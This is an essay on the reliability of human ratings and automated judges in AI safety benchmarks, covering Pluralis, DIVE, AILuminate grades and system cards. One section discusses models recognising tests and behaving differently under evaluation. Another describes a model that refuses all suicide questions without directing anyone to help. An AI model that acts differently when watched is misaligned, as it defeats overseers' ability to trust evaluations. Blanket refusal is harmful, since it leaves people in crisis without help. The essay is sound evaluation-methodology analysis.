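The policy raters and both classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, missed a large share of the images that DIVE's diverse raters judged to show bias. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer of the explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones. Developers who checked a classifier only against policy raters might not notice that it misses bias, because the policy raters miss much of it too.

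The size of the gap is less certain. Policy raters had called about 53% of the original collection unsafe, and their rate in DIVE is much lower partly because the researchers favored images on which those raters had disagreed. The diverse raters' verdict also used the higher of each person's two scores, for harm to themselves and harm to others, so an image could count as unsafe even if most raters found it harmless to themselves. On average, only about 15 of the roughly 32 raters gave an image its most common score. Classifiers also follow their own policies, so some misses may reflect a narrower definition of harm. Because nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, the researchers cannot tell whether training or background explains what those raters missed.

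### Items with more than one reasonable label

A rater may consider both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable answers but have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues show that forcing this choice can lead evaluators to select the wrong automated judge.

Suppose 40 of 100 raters call the chilli answer unsafe and 60 call it safe. A company wants to block any answer if at least half of raters think "unsafe" is a reasonable rating for it. If all the raters think only their own rating is reasonable, that share is 40% and the company should allow the answer. But if half of those who chose "safe" think "unsafe" would also have been reasonable, the share is 70% and the company should block it. The votes are identical in both cases, so the company cannot tell from them whether a judge that blocks the answer is right.

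The researchers tested how much this matters on 11 existing rating tasks, asking eight commercial language models for both a single answer and all the answers they considered reasonable. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single answers, but its decisions on what to block were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh of the eight on that agreement. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* adds a ninth model and puts the largest loss at 31%.

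These figures depend on assumptions, because the datasets contained only the single answer each person gave. The researchers modelled which other answers people would have accepted, and varied how often people would have done so within the range observed in language models. They also assumed that this tendency was the same for every item in a task. The example shows that a ranking of judges can change, but measuring how often it does would require ratings from people.

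The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, evaluators can ask raters to mark every answer they would accept, then compare how often people and the judge mark each one. If evaluators already have single answers, they can collect both single answers and all acceptable answers for a small sample. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. If they can't collect more ratings, comparing the full spread of votes usually works better than comparing majority labels.

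### Consistency without agreement

A judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, introduce Demo-SafetyBench, a set of 43,050 prompts based on DICES and sorted into 14 kinds of harm. Each prompt comes with a demographic profile. Three language models scored the prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and the researchers calculated

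internal reliability = variance between kinds of harm ÷ (variance between + variance within kinds of harm)

The share of variation in a model's scores that lies between topics was 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.69 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.55 for Gemma-7B. The calculation uses no human ratings. A program that gave every prompt about self-harm a 0.9 and every prompt about privacy a 0.3 would reach a perfect 1, even though it could not distinguish a request for help from a request for instructions.

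The benchmark also treats small differences between demographic profiles as a strength. But if real groups judge some prompts differently, a model that ignored the profiles would get the best possible result while being wrong about those groups. The paper gives GPT-4o's demographic sensitivity as 0.119 in one place and 0.092 in another. Neither figure fits the group averages it lists. Those range from 0.36 to 0.46, which would give a sensitivity of less than 0.003 under the paper's formula. Comparing the models' scores with the DICES raters' answers would have been more informative.

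Consistency is still worth checking, because a judge that changes its verdict between runs adds noise to every score. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that language models can give the same text different scores on repeated runs. Naseem and colleagues used settings that remove most of this randomness, so their results could not show this variation.

### Simulated raters

Some researchers hope that a language model could imitate raters from different groups. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with a small Gemma model (4 billion parameters). They had it score the DIVE images from 0 to 4, either with no group mentioned or from the perspective of one of the 30 demographic groups. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the model's scores and each group's averaged about 0.02 when the model was given no group and 0.23 when it was given one. Adding examples of human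 ratings made no difference overall.

The improvement may have little to do with the groups. Only the prompt that named a group defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, and that definition alone could have raised the correlation. The correlation also rose by a similar amount for every group. To separate the two explanations, researchers could define the scale without naming a group, or name the wrong group and see whether the correlation falls.

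Results with stronger models are not encouraging for this use either. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's confidence intervals for offensiveness were least trustworthy when it was prompted to answer as a member of the group. In *PluriHarms*, GPT-4.1 did better when it had a person's earlier ratings, but someone has to collect those ratings first.

Simulating raters has strong practical advantages. DIVE's 637 raters each received $22.50 for about 37 minutes of work, a total of roughly $14,300 and 390 hours. At the speed Naseem and colleagues report for Gemma-7B, one GPU could produce as many text ratings in under four hours. Nobody would have to look at violent or degrading images, and evaluators could repeat the test for each new model version.

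The main objection is that a simulated group can turn a slight tendency into a stereotype. If 55% of women and 45% of men would flag an image, a model that gives the most likely answer for each group will have every simulated woman flag it and every simulated man pass it, which erases the disagreement within each group. Making the answers more random would help only if the model had the percentages right, which evaluators cannot know without asking real people. Thirty simulated groups would also share the blind spots of the one model that simulates them. If that model did not recognise a new slur, none of its simulated raters would object to it.

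Simulated raters are easier to defend when they apply a written policy, because evaluators can check their verdicts against the text. They can also help evaluators find confusing questions before recruiting people. But the evidence so far gives evaluators little reason to trust simulated raters as a guide to what a group of people thinks.

Automated judges can still reduce how much harmful material people see, for example by screening answers first. But if people review only the answers a judge flags, they will never see the harmful ones it misses and can't estimate its sensitivity. Evaluators therefore need people to read a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

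## What published safety scores can support

A safety score usually reaches the public as part of a comparison, such as a developer's claim that its new model is safer than the last one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the company means by this that the new model "scored better on a set of evals [evaluations] someone built". Customers probably take "safer" to mean something broader.

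Getting from the score to the broader claim takes several assumptions, and *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify theirs. Five of them matter when the score depends on human ratings:

1. Other raters from the same pool would produce a similar score.
2. The raters stand for the people the claim concerns.
3. The raters' question captures the harm the claim concerns.
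4. An automated judge, if there is one, reproduces the raters' answers.
5. The difference between the models exceeds the uncertainty.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, so good evidence for one cannot replace evidence for another.

### Ratings and answers that repeat

The most direct test of repeatability is to have new raters from the same pool judge a sample of the same answers. Suppose a panel of five calls 12% of the old model's answers and 8% of the new model's answers unsafe, while a second panel's figures are 9% and 10%. Even if the evaluators chose the right pool and the right question, the improvement depended on the first panel's taste. Its members may have liked the new model's polite refusals, for example. A margin of error based only on the number of prompts would not account for this difference between panels.

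For a safety score to be repeatable, the model's answers must be consistent too. *Pluralis v0.1* tests how models handle local laws and customs in six Asian countries and territories. Most of its prompts pair a question and a picture that each look harmless, such as "Should I gift this?" and a photo of a clock. In a pilot with about 150 prompts, the researchers collected three answers to each prompt from the same model. All three answers had the same safety label for 97% of Singapore's English prompts, but for only 80% of the Korean-language prompts.

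The full benchmark nevertheless uses one answer per prompt so that it can cover more prompts. That is reasonable for calculating an average score, but it provides only weak evidence that a model fails on a particular custom.

### Raters who stand for someone

To support a claim about a population, evaluators have to name the population and compare the raters with it. They can also have a second pool of raters re-rate some of the answers.

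The Singapore ratings in Pluralis show how this step can fail even when raters agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.91, but nine of the 15 raters spoke Malay and the other six spoke Tamil. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out Chinese Singaporeans, the country's largest ethnic group. In Chinese culture, a clock is a taboo gift because the phrase for giving one sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. A panel of Malay and Tamil speakers could unanimously approve an answer that recommends a clock as a gift, and another panel like it would probably do the same.

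### A question that misses the harm

Human ratings can be reliable without being valid. If raters answer the wrong question, repeating the measurement gives the same misleading result, even when the raters represent the right people and agree with each other.

In 2023, Anthropic described a mistake of this kind with BBQ, a test of social bias on which 0 means no bias. Some of the company's models scored 0 because they were not answering the questions. The scores looked like progress until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

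Refusal rates can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic points out that a model could refuse every question about suicide and score well on a refusal test, but fail to direct anyone to human help (Caroline Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Suppose 100 people in crisis write to each of two models. Model A refuses all of them without offering help. Model B answers all of them, but while it directs 95 to a crisis service, it gives dangerous advice to the other five. The table shows the failure rates under three definitions.

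| What counts as a failure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer other than a refusal | 0% | 100% |
| Dangerous advice | 0% | 5% |
| Dangerous advice, or a refusal without help | 100% | 5% |

Model A is safer under two of the three definitions and model B under the third, even if raters agree on every label. More raters would not settle which definition is right. To decide that, evaluators need people who know what happens to someone in crisis after each kind of reply, and ideally evidence from real use.

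A narrow test can be a good one if the claims based on it are equally narrow. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols. That result is not direct evidence that the model could help someone rescue a failed experiment. Batalis doesn't fault the test, only conclusions that go beyond it.

### Judges and margins of error

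To show that an automated judge reproduces human ratings, evaluators need its error rates for each model they compare. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a judge can pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning. Suppose an old model and a new one both give harmful answers 10% of the time, but the new one adds a warning to half of its harmful answers, and the judge passes those while catching all the others. The reported rate falls from 10% to 5%, although human raters would have found no improvement.

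The last step can fail even if every earlier step holds. On the English prompts for Pakistan, Pluralis reports a violation rate of 0% and the grade "Excellent" for one system, and 5.88% and "Good" for another. It reports testing the systems on the entire dataset, which includes 200 of these prompts, but no whole number of violations in 200 answers gives 5.88%. One violation in 17 answers does, and the other scores for these prompts also fit totals of 16 or 17 answers.

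If so, a single answer separates "Excellent" from "Good". A system that gives unsafe answers 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of giving no unsafe answers in 17. The paper gives ranges for many of its grades but not for these two, because its ranges reflect differences between judges, not the small number of answers.

### What 284 papers report

Readers can check these steps only if evaluators publish the evidence. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers publish it when people judge long texts written by language models. They started with 9,172 papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used keywords and language models to find 1,891 that seemed to use human evaluation of long texts. They sampled 356 of these and found that 284 actually did.

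Five people divided the 284 papers among themselves and checked each against 20 criteria. They gave credit for any information, however little.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| What the raters judged, such as accuracy or relevance | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | About 30% |
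| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the number of items | None |

More than half of the papers gave no agreement figure. Some had only one rater, but only 51% of the papers with several raters gave a figure. Mei and colleagues do not treat a missing figure as proof of bad work, since measuring agreement may be inappropriate when raters settle their differences by discussion. They also warn that reporting agreement is not enough to show that an evaluation is good.

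Papers that reported the numbers used a median of three raters and 170 items. A study of that size can easily miss a moderate difference between two models. Half of the papers used language models as judges. Those that had people check the judges were not noticeably better at describing how those people worked.

Only 26 of the 284 papers were about safety and jailbreaking, so the percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks. The percentages also cover only what researchers reported. A team may have measured agreement and left out the result to save space.

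Reporting of rater agreement may have improved over time. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) cites an earlier review in which 18% of 135 papers analysed agreement. In *LongEval* (2023), which looked at evaluations of long summaries, 12 of 44 papers (27%) did so, and only two released the raw ratings. But the reviews covered different kinds of papers, which could partly explain the rise.

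Even careful authors can make mistakes in these figures. Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 in their methods section for their own answers to yes-or-no questions, but they give 73% and 0.54 for the same work in the sample paragraph they offer other researchers as a template.

### What Pluralis reports about its raters

By these standards, *Pluralis v0.1* is unusually open. It reports that three bilingual people with experience of the place rated each answer, and it defines "unsafe" as encouraging or enabling harm, illegal acts or danger under local law and custom. It also describes the raters, in more detail for some places than others.

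| Place and prompts | Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Volunteers | 0.91 or higher |
| India | 12 people, four for each language; all Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Korea, English prompts | Nine people from a vendor, most of them in Seoul | Above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | Nine co-authors, eight of them graduate students | About 0.5 |
| Pakistan | Volunteers | 0.35 to 0.65 |
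| Singapore | Nine Malay and six Tamil speakers; the vendor did not record religion | 0.91 or higher |
| Taiwan | Volunteers | 0.35 to 0.65 |

Some of the demographic information for Singapore and Korea came from a voluntary survey that 34 of 107 people answered after the work. Those who skipped it may differ from those who replied.

The language, the wording of the prompts or the choice of raters could explain the gap between the two Korean figures, because a different group of people rated each set of prompts. The paper treats the gap as a sign that Korean raters disagreed more about Korean prompts. Both groups would have to rate some of each other's prompts to separate these explanations.

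An alpha close to 1 is also surprisingly high for volunteers judging cultural taste. According to the paper, ratings were consolidated differently in different places. If raters in Bangladesh settled their differences before anyone calculated alpha, the figure would measure their agreement after discussion rather than how often they agreed on their own.

According to one passage, three people rated every answer, but others refer to a subset or a stratified sample. The reference label is a majority vote, but raters could choose "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and the main text does not explain what happens when all three choose differently. Such splits might be rare, but they are most likely on contested items, where the label matters most.

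According to the paper, the automated judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On systems with few violations, it missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people identified. At that rate, if people found 50 violations in 1,000 answers, the judge would catch only 16 to 20 of them. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions until its disagreement with people on a validation set fell below a target. Because they used that set to decide when to stop, it could not serve as an independent test of the judge.

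Pluralis publishes a range for each grade, from what the most lenient judge would have given to what the strictest would have given. For 24 of the 42 safety grades, the range extends to "Poor" although the grade itself is better. A buyer could not safely choose between the systems from these grades, and Pluralis calls its results preliminary.

### What an AILuminate grade means

Pluralis bases its grading on AILuminate's. AILuminate's top grade has a fixed limit, but the other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference model. In Pluralis, a system with less than 1.5 times the reference model's rate is at least "Good", one with at least 1.5 but less than three times the rate is "Fair", and one with three times the rate or more is "Poor".

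Because the grades are relative, a system can earn a good one even when the judge flags many of its answers. In Pluralis, one system earned "Good" for cultural appropriateness on Korea's English prompts although the judge flagged 43% of its answers. A relative grade can also change without any change to the system. If MLCommons replaced the reference model with one that had half as many violations, a system that had matched the old model would drop from "Good" to "Fair".

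For AILuminate's first full version, three policy raters labelled each answer in a sample. Readers can't tell from a grade alone how often these raters agreed or how often the judges were wrong about a particular system. Anyone using grades to compare two products would need to look for both figures in the technical documents.

Outsiders also have limited means of checking the judges. Pluralis follows MLCommons' guidelines and withholds the names of the judge models so that developers cannot tune their systems to score well with those judges. This is a good reason, but withholding the names also prevents other researchers from running the same judges on answers they have labelled themselves. MLCommons could address this by letting outside researchers submit labelled answers and publishing the judges' error rates.

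### Anthropic's advice and its own system card

Anthropic's evaluation advice of November 2026 addresses two of these gaps. According to Ryan, it recommends checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. A separate Anthropic guide adds that evaluators should publish the agreement between graders and experts, consider grading with a different model from the one being tested, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. The advice matters for Anthropic's own results because the company uses its models, supplemented by human review, to grade Claude's answers in safety evaluations.

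The advice is sound, but readers would also need to know how many experts there were and how often they agreed with each other.

Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. As Business Standard explains, the company fails a model if any of its responses in a simulated conversation is inappropriate. This can catch a user who extracts harmful information step by step, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently of each other, it will fail about 10% of harmless conversations with five responses and 26% of those with 15. Such scores are therefore comparable only if the conversations were of similar length.

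A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes a test of how much the model helps with difficult scientific work. Participants used the model on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

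These human ratings assess what a model can do rather than harmful content, but similar questions apply. A result of 13 out of 16 people is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 54% to 96% among similar participants. Their answers are also guesses about what would have happened without the model, which a control group could test. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days might come from a stronger model, more ambitious participants or different graders. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many graders judged each report and whether the same graders judged the work done with both models.

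Mowshowitz also says he cannot tell what result would have made Anthropic place the model in a higher risk category. A precise score does little to support a decision if nobody has said in advance which scores would lead to which decision.

### When a model recognises the test

Correct labels can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. For the Mythos 5.2 card, a judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card offers little or no estimate of how such beliefs change the model's behaviour.

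The objection is fair, because a model that recognises a test could behave either better or worse in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about the test itself. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect if models behaved better when tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so in this study the test was a better guide to which model was safer than to how often each would misbehave. The finding concerns warnings and may not apply to other areas, such as advice about self-harm.

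The same post lists what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system cards cover, including whether agents get round restrictions, mislead users or expose sensitive data. It says these tests compare responses with defined criteria but does not discuss human raters. Readers of those cards should therefore check who or what applied the criteria, and how often a second person reached the same verdict.

### Secret tests and outside evaluators

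Some recent safeguards protect other parts of an evaluation. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and two other organisations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the pilot runs a Gemini model and a confidential benchmark together inside a secure computing environment. The evaluators cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google cannot see the test prompts.

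Keeping the prompts secret from developers helps keep them out of training data. A model trained on the prompts may do well by recognising them. Secrecy does not make the labels more accurate, however. A judge that misses two thirds of violations will still miss them inside the secure environment, and raters who misunderstand a custom will still misunderstand it when the prompt is secret.

The name could also confuse readers who know the term from medicine. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, which keeps expectations from influencing the assessment. The equivalent for safety ratings would be to hide from raters which model wrote an answer. Isaac and colleagues do not discuss raters in their announcement, so readers cannot tell whether the pilot did this.

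Outside evaluators could do more to check labels if they have access to them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. A team with that access could ask for individual ratings, rerun the majority vote and have its own raters judge a sample. But an evaluator who checks only the calculations would repeat any mistakes in the company's labels.

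### Why evaluators publish so little

Good ratings are expensive. Pluralis would need about 58,000 sets of judgments (6,448 × 3 × 3) to have three raters for every answer from all three systems, and each rater would have to know the language and the place. This cost helps explain why panels are small and why evaluators use automated judges, but it hardly explains why they leave out the number of raters, which they already know and can print in one line. Mei and colleagues fit most of the documentation they ask for into a single paragraph, though they accept that documentation takes time that a fast-moving team may prefer to spend on its next model.

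Raters' privacy is a stronger reason for caution. The Tamil-language group in India had four members, and Pluralis gives the group's religion, median age, gender split and home towns. A neighbour might recognise one of the members. If the dataset also linked each person's votes to such a profile, the neighbour could learn what that rater thought of a joke about religion, which could put the rater in danger in some places. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using random identifiers and broad categories, and by reporting results only for groups above a minimum size. They could also show the detailed records to an outside evaluator without publishing them.

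Test items can also leak online, where developers can find them and train on them, and some prompts or answers would help people who want to cause harm. Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work, and says some of the information is commercially sensitive. These are reasons to withhold prompts and answers, but the number of raters, their instructions for breaking ties and the alpha for each type of harm seem unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor.

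### What to look for in a published score

A reader who finds that a report omits something from the list below should not assume that the evaluators never did it. The claim simply lacks that support until they provide it. The most useful items are:

- how many people rated each answer, and how many took part in all
- who they were, how the evaluators recruited them, and which population they are supposed to represent
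- the exact question and guidelines, and whether raters applied a policy or gave their own views
- agreement between raters, together with the share of "unsafe" votes
- the rule for merging votes, including ties and "unsure" answers
- an automated judge's error rates for each model, measured on human labels that played no part in building it
- a margin of error for the difference between the models that allows for the choice of both raters and prompts
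- the individual ratings, or the name of an outside evaluator who has examined them
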